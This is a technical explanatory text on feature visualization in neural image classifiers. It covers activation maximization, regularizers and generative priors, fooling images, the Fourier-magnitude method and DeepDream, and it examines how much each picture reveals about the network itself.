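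Simonyan and colleagues used the penalized form to produce class images. They started from a zero image, maximized S_c(I) − λ‖I‖² in a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and added the average training image at the end. Here S_c(I) is the logit of class c for the image I. Because a deep network is not linear, λ can affect the pattern as well as the contrast. The network had been trained with labels, so Simonyan and colleagues already knew which output belonged to which class and did not need a second labelled set to find it. Their images contained recognizable parts of objects, such as dog faces and fox ears, often repeated within one image and seen from different angles.

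### Which activation to raise

The procedure works for any number that has a gradient with respect to the pixels. Four choices are common:

| Target | What the search raises | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One filter's output at one position | Only the neuron's receptive field changes |
| Channel | One filter's outputs at all positions together | The pattern can appear anywhere and repeat |
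| Logit | The score of one class | Features of similar classes may appear too |
| Class probability | The score of one class relative to all others | Features that the other classes share count for less |

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel objective. (Raising the activations of a whole layer at once gives DeepDream, which has a section of its own.)

Most researchers maximize logits to make class images. Maximizing probabilities gives poorer results, and the usual explanation is that the search can raise a class's probability by suppressing the other classes. With the earlier logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probability of the first class rises at a rate of 0.115 per unit for a small increase in its own logit and 0.102 per unit for a small decrease in the second. Removing evidence for the rival class is nearly as effective as adding evidence for the target class,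 and it need not put anything recognizable in the image.

The gradient of the probability P_c, which Nguyen and colleagues write out in their 2019 survey, shows why optimizing through the softmax might be harder:

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x)

On a noise image, a network with 1,000 classes may give the chosen class a probability P_c of about 0.001. The gradient of P_c is P_c times the gradient of log P_c, so it is about a thousand times smaller, and the search barely moves. Maximizing log P_c removes this factor without changing the gradient's direction. Both objectives increase when the other classes' logits fall, so if the logarithm gives good pictures where the plain probability does not, lowering those logits can't be the cause of the bad ones.

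Nguyen and colleagues report that maximizing the logarithm of the probability works well, though their method also used a strong model of natural images. But *Feature Visualization* reports that a mathematically equivalent trick seemed no better than raw probabilities. The cause is still unsettled. Logits remain in use. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) maximized them in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and gave the usual explanation for doing so.

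An image optimized for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to activate the "impala" logit too, because the two antelopes look alike, and it can even activate the "impala" logit more strongly. A researcher who wants to know how the network distinguishes hartebeests from other classes may therefore prefer to optimize the probability or its logarithm.

### Why the result is noise

On a modern image classifier, the plain procedure usually fails. The activation becomes very high, but the image fills with high-frequency patterns, in which brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. Tuning the step size does not help. According to *Feature Visualization*, a long enough search also produces some of what the unit detects in real images, but the noise dominates the picture.

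Noise can excite a unit because small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a logit changes, on average, by 0.01 for each unit of change in a pixel value. Moving each of an image's 150,528 values by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the logit, would raise it by about 15 if the network were linear over that range. A person would hardly notice the change to the image. Where neighbouring pixels have gradients of opposite sign, one gets lighter and the other darker, and repeated steps produce a pattern like television static.

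The same arithmetic underlies adversarial examples. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) described photographs that a network misclassified after a change too small for people to see, such as a school bus that became an "ostrich". Nguyen and colleagues point out that activation maximization easily produces such images when it starts from a real photograph instead of a random image. Unlike a random image, the photograph of the school bus is already recognizable, and the search can stop after a change so small that the result still looks like a bus.

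The architecture makes some of these patterns worse. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how this happens in a convolution with a stride greater than 1. On the backward pass, each output position sends its gradient to all the pixels under its filter. If the filter is 3 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time, neighbouring placements overlap by one pixel, so pixels along a row alternate between receiving gradient from one placement and from two. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions and others one. With equal weights, this produces a checkerboard in the gradient whatever the unit responds to, and each step adds some of it to the image.

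This happens whenever the stride does not divide the filter width. In InceptionV1's first layer, which has filters 7 pixels wide and a stride of 2, the counts range from 9 to 16. Training could in principle find weights that balance the overlaps, but Odena and colleagues found that it rarely does so completely in networks that generate images. Max pooling adds a less regular pattern, probably because it sends the whole gradient to the one position that held the maximum.

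It is unknown how much of the noise comes from strides and pooling. Odena and colleagues suggested that a gradient concentrated on a few pixels might also make adversarial examples worse, but they did not test it. Many small changes can add up even without strides, so removing strides would probably not remove the whole problem.

### Images that fool a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, measured how confident a classifier can be about an image that people can't recognize. They tested LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and a version of AlexNet. Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image so far for each class and makes a randomly altered copy of one of them. If the network gives the copy a higher probability for any class than it gave that class's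 best image, the copy replaces that image.

Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel changes independently and the search starts from random noise. In the indirect encoding, a small program computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition. People had already used this kind of program to breed recognizable pictures on a website, so the researchers hoped that the evolved images would be recognizable too, but most of them were not.

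| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on all real validation photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. The direct encoding failed for most ImageNet classes, but for 45 classes it produced static that AlexNet assigned to the class with at least 99% confidence. Gradient ascent on the class probability also produced mostly unrecognizable images, with confidence reaching 99.99%. A search can therefore find such noise without computing gradients, though with much more difficulty on the larger network.

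The indirectly encoded images contained features associated with their target classes. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the search needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others. In many images with a repeated element, removing some copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. This suggests that the network adds up local evidence regardless of whether the parts form a whole.

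If the features come from the training data, other networks should respond to them too. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved for one of them. Both were more than 99% confident about 6.1% of the images. AlexNet and InceptionV1 agreed on about 20%, far above the 0.1% expected by chance among 1,000 classes. So some of the content of these images is common to networks trained on ImageNet, but much of it is specific to the network used in the search.

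Nguyen and colleagues attributed the high confidence to the fact that a classifier learns the probability of each label given an image, p(y|x), but not how likely the image itself is, p(x). Training draws boundaries between the classes, but the region assigned to a class can be much larger than the part of it that contains photographs. An image deep inside that region gets a confident label even if it resembles nothing in the training set.

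They also tried to make the networks harder to fool by retraining them with fooling images as an extra class. For LeNet, 15 rounds of this made no lasting difference, and the median confidence for new fooling images in the last round was 99.15%. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the breeding website into the fooling class, so it had at least partly learned to detect the image generator's style rather than the absence of an object.

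The noisy image that feature visualization can produce is in one sense correct, because the method searches all possible images for the one that excites a unit most, and nearly all of them look like static. Researchers usually want to know what excites the unit among images it might actually receive, so they have to add a regularizer, a preference for natural-looking images.

### Causes and correlates

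Dataset examples already look natural, so there has to be some reason for not simply using those. *Feature Visualization* gives one: optimization separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely correlates with the causes. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Things that occur together in photographs appear together in a unit's dataset examples, whichever of them the unit responds to. If a unit responds to branches, many of its top photographs may contain birds.
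2. A person who sees only those photographs therefore can't tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.
3. Optimization changes a pixel only in a direction that raises the activation. If birds make no difference to the unit, nothing draws a bird into the image.
4. So whatever appears in the optimized image is there because it raises the activation.

The linear case shows this. Suppose the filter has a third weight of zero, w = (3, 4, 0), and the third pixel is bright in every photograph where the first is. All the dataset examples will then have a bright third pixel, but the optimized image with λ = 0.5 is (3, 4, 0), where the third pixel is blank.

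The argument is weaker for a real network. A researcher can use photographs to tell whether a unit responds to a bird or to the branch it sits on if the dataset includes bare branches and flying birds, or by covering the bird and measuring the activation again, as Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square. The ambiguity affects people who look only at the top few photographs.

When researchers optimize an image only for a unit's activation, everything the optimization adds helps cause that activation, including the noise that makes up most of the image. To make the image readable, they add a regularizer, and some of what then appears may come from the regularizer instead of the unit.

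One optimized image is not enough to establish which features a unit needs. In *Feature Visualization*, a single image for one InceptionV1 channel had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The channel's dataset examples, which included a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour, broadly confirmed this and helped to correct the first interpretation.

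The argument also depends on the assumptions that what drives a unit to its maximum also drives it at ordinary levels, and that people interpret the pictures correctly. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues object in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) that a function's extreme points do not describe the whole function. They found that optimized images were about as helpful to people as dataset examples for predicting how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's response.

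The best support for the argument comes from cases where researchers used an optimized image to form a guess and then tested it on real data. Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images contained branches but no birds. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still included a bird. In another case, the optimized videos for a network that recognizes activities looked like unrelated frames, which suggested that frame order did not matter. Shuffling the frames of real videos left the network's top label much the same. Without the optimized images, people might not have thought to check either cause, but confirming them required the tests on real data.

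## How much of the picture comes from the regularizer

A regularizer makes an optimized image readable by steering the search away from noise, but it also affects what the image shows. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arrange the methods on a spectrum by how strongly they constrain the search. An unconstrained search produces noise, while the most constrained one allows only photographs from the dataset, which can't separate what causes a unit to respond from what appears alongside the cause. Penalties on fine detail, random transformations of the image, and priors learned from photographs fall in between. Stronger constraints make images more realistic, but also more likely to show something that merely accompanies what the unit responds to.

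### Penalties on fine detail

A penalty R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and the search maximizes a(x) − R(x) instead of the activation alone. Another option is to clean up the image after every step with an operator r, such as a slight blur:

x ← r(x + ε ∂a/∂x)

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) preferred operators to penalties because operators are more general and need not correspond to any penalty.

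Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used it to reconstruct photographs from a layer's activations:

R(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^(β/2)

The sum runs over all pixel positions (i, j). For a single row of pixels, R adds up the differences between neighbours, each raised to the power β:

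| Row | Pixels | R with β = 1 | R with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 | 16 | 64 |
| Sharp edge | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Gradual ramp | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 |

The regularizer penalizes noise heavily at both β = 1 and β = 2. With β = 1, it penalizes a sharp edge no more than a ramp, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their reconstructions. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but made the images look washed out, because it penalized sharp edges heavily too.

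Blurring has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues tried it in their 2014 work on fooling images, applying a very narrow blur after every step. If each pixel becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the inner pixels of the noisy row all become 2, which removes the noise, but the edge 0, 0, 4, 4 also softens to 0, 1, 3, 4. The picture for a unit that responds to fine texture may therefore lack that texture. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces this problem.

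Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring, a decay that shrinks all pixel values, and two kinds of clipping. One kind sets the faintest pixels to zero. The other zeroes the pixels that contribute least to the activation, with each contribution estimated as the pixel's value times its gradient. Without clipping, every pixel drifts towards some pattern that raises the activation slightly, and these patterns fill the background.

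### Random transformations

A useful image should still activate the unit after a small shift or rotation. The search can therefore apply a new random transformation τ at each step to maximize the average activation over these transformations, E[a(τ(x))].

Randomly shifting the image during optimization lets broad patterns build up while suppressing pixel-level noise. Suppose the gradient along a row of pixels alternates between +1 and −1 and is tied to exact positions in the network's input. Shifting the image by one pixel reverses the sign each pixel receives, so the changes cancel over many random shifts. If the gradient is instead +1 over a wide stretch and −1 over the next, a one-pixel shift changes the sign only at the boundaries, so most of the changes add up. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a penalty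 on high frequencies.

### Changing the path of the search

Preconditioning reduces noise in the gradient instead of in the image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each it contains. The method in *Feature Visualization* optimizes these amounts, z, instead of the pixels. A fixed matrix A scales the waves, with the fine ones scaled down, and converts them to pixels, so x = Az. By the chain rule, a gradient step in z changes the image as follows:

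x ← x + ε A Aᵀ ∂a/∂x

If A is invertible, this change is zero exactly where the ordinary gradient is zero, so the peaks stay where they were and only the path to them changes. For example, suppose an image is made of one broad wave and one fine wave, with strengths u and v, and the activation is −½(u − 1)² − ½(v − 1)², which peaks where both strengths are 1. Starting from zero with ε = 0.5, ten ordinary steps bring both strengths to 0.999. If A scales the fine wave by 0.1, ten steps bring the broad wave to 0.999 but the fine wave only to 0.049. With enough steps, the fine wave would reach 1 too.

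An activation with many peaks complicates this, because a search that takes a different path may climb a different peak. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the preconditioner only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is merely slow. But the preconditioner seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even when all other regularizers are off. The difference hardly matters for a search that stops after a fixed number of steps. For example, the two-wave image would contain almost no fine detail after ten steps, even though the objective does not penalize fine detail.

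Colours need the same treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training set and used the Cholesky decomposition to get colour coordinates that vary independently.

For most of the pictures in the essay, they optimized an image in this colour-decorrelated Fourier space for 2,560 steps. They used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable, with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step they transformed the image in this order:

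1. Pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

This recipe includes statistics of photographs, in its colour correlations and frequency scaling, but no model of what objects look like.

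### Priors learned from photographs

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced hand-made penalties with a generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The generator learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations they produced in the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. Training rewarded it for matching the photograph's pixels and the features that CaffeNet computes from them, and for producing images that another network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, classified as real.

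To visualize a unit, they kept both networks fixed and searched for the best code h:

h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

where G(h) is the generated image and λ = 0.005. They also clipped each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image into the code, so a single step can change a whole object. When they tried generators for convolutional layers, the pictures contained repeated fragments, perhaps because each number in such a code controls only a small area.

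The results looked far more like photographs than earlier ones, but the images for one unit were all much alike. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, they showed close-ups of one plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by treating the search as sampling from a probability distribution. Bayes' rule says that p(x|y), the probability of an image given a class, is proportional to p(x) · p(y|x). Here p(x) is the prior and p(y|x) comes from the classifier. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each step becomes

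x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term pulls the image towards a generic realistic one, the ε₂ term pulls it towards the chosen class, and the noise adds variety. Older methods fit the same formula. Unregularized search has ε₁ = 0, and decaying the pixel values is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on a blank image.

The prior's gradient comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input. The difference between its output and its input, divided by the variance of the noise, approximates ∂log p(x)/∂x. The best version applied the autoencoder to the generator's code instead of the pixels, with ε₁ = 0.00001 and ε₂ = 1. Larger values of ε₁ made the images more generic and less typical of the class.

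The images for "cardoon" now varied about as much as random photographs of the class. Yosinski and colleagues had identified a channel in AlexNet's fifth layer as a face detector. For that channel, the method produced human faces, dog faces and things that barely resembled faces, such as the windows of a house.

### What in the picture is evidence about the unit

The pictures for the "cardoon" unit went from one composition to many, although the unit itself stayed the same. Yosinski and colleagues saw similar changes with simpler regularizers when they tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other. For the "gorilla" output, one combination gave fine patterns, another broad ones, and another a few important regions on an otherwise empty image. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), such differences arise because the regularizer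 effectively determines the search space.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compare the images that seven methods produced for the same output units. Under several of the simpler priors, the "bell pepper" image may show pieces of pepper scattered across the picture, whereas the generator gives more natural colours and realistic overall shapes. One possible explanation is that the unit responds only to shiny green skin and the generator supplied the shape. Another is that the unit responds to the whole pepper, but a search that changes pixels separately raises the activation more easily by adding pieces than by forming a whole one.

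Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, argues that regularization is already an interpretation. Units respond to patterns that people may have no concept for, and the regularizer makes these patterns look like natural images. On this view, a readable picture is a translation, so its readability is not evidence that the unit represents anything a person would recognize.

A prior can add content to the image that the filter ignores. For example, the linear filter w = (3, 4, 0) ignores the third pixel, and with the penalty ½‖x‖², the best image was the filter itself. If the penalty is instead ½xᵀC⁻¹x, where C holds the correlations between pixels in photographs, the gradient is zero at x = Cw. When the first and third pixels have a correlation of 0.9 and neither correlates with the second, the best image is (3, 4, 2.7). The third pixel is bright because, in photographs, it is usually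 bright when the first one is. Both images have an activation of 25, so comparing their activations would not reveal the added content.

This weakens an argument that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues made for synthesizing images. They wrote that if the image for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, people can be more confident that the unit has learned to use grass. But a generator that learned from photographs of lawn mowers on lawns may add grass even if the unit doesn't use it.

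Defenders of regularization reply that a generic prior only rules out unnatural images, so whatever appears in the picture must come from the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi reason this way about their reconstructions, which start from noise and use only a layer's activations and a generic prior. Yosinski and colleagues point to their images of beetles, which have structure spanning more than 100 pixels. They used blurring, decay and clipping as priors, none of which contains information about beetles. They conclude that a classifier stores more than the details that distinguish its classes, for example a jaguar's four legs as well as its spots.

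The reply is convincing for the shapes in those images, but less so for smoothness, blank backgrounds or missing texture, because the priors favour these. Ruling out images isn't always harmless either. For example, a prior that excluded every image whose first and third pixels differ would also brighten the third pixel. How much a prior can add to a picture depends on how specific it is. A generator trained on ImageNet can add a beetle, for instance, while blurring can't.

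The objection is therefore strongest for generators, and their makers took it seriously. From their pictures, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had concluded that even CaffeNet's last layer captures a lot of an object's overall structure. To check that the structure did not come from the generator, they trained three new networks, each with 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The alterations were:

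- cutting each photograph into quarters and reassembling them in random order
- swapping the colour channels
- blurring.

The same generator produced all the images. Those for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal.

In another test, the researchers took five classes whose pictures usually lacked a standard view, such as "school bus". Only 2% of the training photographs for that class showed the standard view. The researchers moved such photographs into separate classes and trained a network on the enlarged set of classes. The new "school bus" unit then produced an entire bus with wheels and windows.

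These experiments show that the generator can produce unnatural images and that changes to what a unit has learned appear in its picture. They don't show that every detail in a picture comes from the unit. Testing this for the lawn mower would require a unit known not to respond to grass. Some results also suggest that the generator affects the pictures. It produced poor human and animal faces, so a missing face is weak evidence about what a unit detects. Its pictures were best for CaffeNet, the network whose features it was trained to invert. They were worse for GoogLeNet and for ResNet, which differs even more from CaffeNet, although both networks classify images well. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that greater depth might also have made the gradients less useful.

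Both teams added to the problem by choosing the settings whose images looked best to them. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found no correlation between how recognizable a picture was and how strongly it activated the neuron. Offert describes how the artist and researcher Gabriel Goh used the generator method on a classifier of pornographic images and found that its "least pornographic" pictures showed hills and streams. Goh attributed them to the negative examples used in training. That is plausible, but a generator of natural images has to produce some image even when the target is the absence of something, so the pictures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

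One way to check the regularizer's influence is to visualize the same unit with a different prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared their images for hidden neurons with those from an older method based on total variation, and the two often showed the same feature but differed in colour and texture. Such a result supports the feature more than its colouring. However, the older method started its search from averages of real photographs, so the priors were not fully independent, and images made with priors that share a bias can match because of that bias rather than because of the unit.

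Comparison with real images gives more independent evidence. Other researchers had covered parts of photographs to find which regions excite each unit in a scene-classification network. The generated pictures mostly led to the same conclusions about the units. The pictures for a unit that responded to television screens also showed people on the screens, which suggests testing on new photographs whether the people affect the unit's response.

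The most direct way to check whether part of a picture matters to the unit is to change that part and measure the activation again. Blanking the third pixel of (3, 4, 2.7) leaves the activation at 25, so that pixel is no evidence about the unit. Similarly, a researcher could replace the grass behind the lawn mower. If the activation falls, the grass matters to the unit, regardless of why the generator drew it. However, the replacement has to look natural enough that it doesn't lower the activation itself.

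### Fixing the spectrum

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tried to produce realistic pictures without a generator. They found that the 2017 recipe fails on many newer networks, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them. They averaged the spectra of ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found far more high-frequency energy than in photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

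Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands lie. Experiments on human vision have found that people recognize objects mainly by phase. Fel and colleagues therefore fix all magnitudes r at their average over ImageNet and optimize only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. Fine detail can no longer take over, because its total strength is fixed. They use just two transformations, random cropping and added noise, and 256 steps. Their method did better than the 2017 recipe on all their automatic measures. Two of them, for the images of 500 classes, were:

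| Network visualized | Distance from real photographs of the class, new method | Same, 2017 recipe | Share that VGG-16 classified correctly, new method | Same, 2017 recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT (transformer) | 1,473 | 1,815 | 64% | 30% |
| ViT (transformer) | 1,097 | 1,817 | 50% | 30% |
| ResNetV2 (convolutional) | 1,248 | 1,837 | 90% | 20% |

VGG-16 was not used to make the images, so its better results on them suggest that the images contain more features that different classifiers share. The distance measure is less informative about the network because it rewards realism, which can come from a method's prior. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a false cue that a network relies on.

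Fixing the magnitudes also rules out some simple images. Evenly spaced stripes have almost all their energy in a few frequencies, and a plain grey field has energy only in its average brightness. If a unit responds most to either, the method can't produce an accurate picture of it.

In these experiments, making the images more realistic also lowered the activation they reached. The images for FlexiViT reached an average logit of about 5 with cropping and noise, and 11.7 without them. The 2017 recipe reached 3.2 with its transformations and 12.4 without them. The readable picture is therefore a compromise between exciting the unit as much as possible and matching a chosen idea of what images should look like.

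Fel and colleagues also average the gradients at each pixel over the whole search and make the areas with small gradients transparent, which hides parts of the picture that the network had little influence on. This takes less computation than editing those parts one by one, but it is limited by how well gradients measure importance.

### The same regularizers on newer networks

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar regularizers to new kinds of networks and units. Zhu and Cangelosi optimized images in Fourier space with random transformations and got clear, localized patterns from three convolutional networks but more diffuse ones from a vision transformer. They attribute the difference to how the transformer combines information from the whole image. The diffuse look may also come partly from the regularizer, since Fel and colleagues found an excess of high frequencies with a similar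 method. Optimizing images for both kinds of network with fixed Fourier magnitudes would help separate the two explanations.

*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) combines the Fourier and colour coordinates with total variation and random transformations, including colour shifts. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 method to visualize directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and compares the results with real images that match each direction. The patterns were consistent, which makes the pictures more credible.

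Other work visualizes the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. *SALVE* (2025) uses a penalty on large pixel values, total variation and random transformations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It optimizes a compressed version of the image that a decoder converts to pixels, and it needs two extra penalties to keep the values within the decoder's range. The study compares single channels with autoencoder features from the same layer and attributes any difference in interpretability to the autoencoder. That inference is sound only if the regularizers suit channels and autoencoder features equally well, so it would be stronger if the difference persisted under other regularizers.

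## DeepDream

DeepDream usually starts from a photograph and increases all the activations in a layer together, whereas activation maximization usually starts from noise and increases the activation of a single unit. Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google in Zurich, developed DeepDream in May 2015, and within two months people were using it to cover their own photographs in eyes and dog faces.

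### Amplifying what is already there

DeepDream changes an image x to increase

D(x) = ½ Σ aᵢ(x)²

where the sum runs over every channel of the layer at every position. The gradient is

∂D/∂x = Σ aᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x

Each term is the change to the pixels that would raise one activation, multiplied by that activation. If two units have activations of 2 and 1, their changes are weighted 2 to 1, and a unit at zero contributes nothing. Maximizing the plain sum of the activations would weight every active unit equally.

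*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, Google's code notebook, instead gives the objective as the norm of the activations. The norm's gradient points in the same direction, and the code rescales every step, so the choice doesn't affect the image.

The weighting matters most when two features compete for the same pixels. Suppose the units at 2 and 1 are linear filters of norm 1 followed by a ReLU, and their dot product is −0.5, so that raising one tends to lower the other. With a step size of 0.2, the activations develop like this:

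| Steps | Stronger unit | Weaker unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 6.1 | 0 |

A feature that starts out only slightly stronger than the others ends up alone in the picture. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the post that introduced the method, describes this feedback loop using a cloud that looks slightly like a bird. Each pass makes the cloud look more like a bird, until a detailed bird appears. The post summarizes the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!"

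A guided version of DeepDream uses a second photograph, the guide, to determine which features grow. As *Informing Artificial Intelligence Generative Techniques using Cognitive Theories of Human Creativity* (2018) explains, it maximizes the dot product between the activations of the two images. The gradient becomes Σ gᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x, where each weight gᵢ is an activation from the guide.

### Jitter, octaves and zoom

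Like other optimized images, these need some protection against noise. One step in the notebook goes as follows:

1. Shift the image by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction, wrapping the edges round. This is the jitter.
2. Run the image up to the chosen layer, by default one in the middle of InceptionV1, and compute the gradient.
3. Rescale the gradient so that colour values change by 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255, and add it to the image.
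4. Shift the image back and clip any values outside the scale.

Because the shifts are random, two runs on one photograph can differ, although *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) calls DeepDream deterministic.

The code works through four sizes of the photograph, called octaves, each 1.4 times as wide as the one before. For a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, the widths are about 373, 522, 731 and 1,024. The code takes ten steps on the smallest copy, then subtracts the unaltered copy to isolate the added detail. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next copy and takes ten more steps. An eye 60 pixels wide in the smallest copy ends up about 165 pixels wide. Because a filter responds to patterns of a certain size in pixels, later steps can put smaller eyes inside it. The photograph stays sharp because the code enlarges only the added detail.

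For animations, the notebook zooms into the finished image by 5% and runs the procedure again. After 100 rounds, the frame covers a part of the original photograph only about 6 pixels wide, so the starting image soon becomes irrelevant and random noise can be used instead. The notebook compares patterns that keep recurring to "basins of attraction", states that a process reaches from many starting points. The artist Gene Kogan switched between layers while zooming, and his *Deepdream prototypes* (2015) reports rarer shapes such as chalice-like bowls. The recurring patterns therefore depend on the layer as well as the network.

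### Strokes, dumbbells and buildings

In Google's post, lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher ones produced complex features and whole objects. *Convolutional neural networks applied to modification of images* (2024) repeated the comparison with Inception v3 on a picture of the Aztec sun stone, one layer at a time. One layer produced lines and squares in the white background, another produced spheres, and another produced snakeskin. The results also depended on the starting photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared on leaves.

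The post also contained class images, optimized from noise with a preference for correlated neighbouring pixels. Those for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and presented this as a training fault that visualization can help correct. A preference for smooth images can't produce an arm, so the arms are good evidence that something arm-like raised the score. Showing that the network fails without an arm would require testing it on photographs of dumbbells alone, and the post doesn't include such a test.

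Another set of pictures, also generated from noise, used a network that MIT researchers had trained to recognize places. These pictures showed buildings and arches instead of animals. Both networks had the GoogLeNet architecture, so the comparison is strong evidence that the training data determine much of the content. The artist Mario Klingemann got a similar result with a model trained on album covers, which had a "skull" category and tended to turn faces into skulls.

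### Why there were so many dogs

In 2012 the organizers of the ImageNet contest replaced 90 of its categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, as Hawranke and Scherffig recount in *Hallucinating canines* (2023). Breeds then made up 120 of the 1,000 categories, and five of the ten categories with the most images. Only three categories were for people, one of them "scuba diver", according to *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020), which explains the dogs in DeepDream's images mainly by how often the network had seen dogs.

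Frequency can't be the whole explanation. The same essay points out that ImageNet also has many household objects, which rarely appear in DeepDream's pictures. It suggests this is because they have little in common visually, whereas all birds have eyes and beaks. Hawranke and Scherffig add that training produces filters for whatever helps tell the categories apart. A network that has to distinguish a Yorkshire terrier from 119 other breeds needs many filters for muzzles, ears and fur, all of which contribute to D(x). Training a network on the same photographs with one label for all dogs would help separate the effect of frequency from the effect of having to distinguish breeds.

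### Whether the network dreams

Journalists and historians soon described the pictures as showing the inner life of a machine. Popular Science's *Now You Can Turn Your Photos Into Computerized Nightmares With 'Deep Dream'* presented them as the way a computer sees the world. The historian of science Arthur I. Miller asks, in *DeepDream*, whether Mordvintsev had found a way to look into the machine's unconscious. In 2025, Kate Vass Galerie's *Alexander Mordvintsev wins the Swiss AI Award 2025* still credited the method with revealing how neural networks "see".

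A DeepDream image shows the result of repeatedly amplifying a network's responses, not how the network processed the original photograph. The network only computes activations and gradients. A short separate program changes the image, and a person chooses the layer, the image sizes and the number of steps. When the network classifies the original photograph, a weak bird-like response to a cloud stays weak and may not affect the answer. DeepDream amplifies that response over dozens of rounds until a bird appears in the image.

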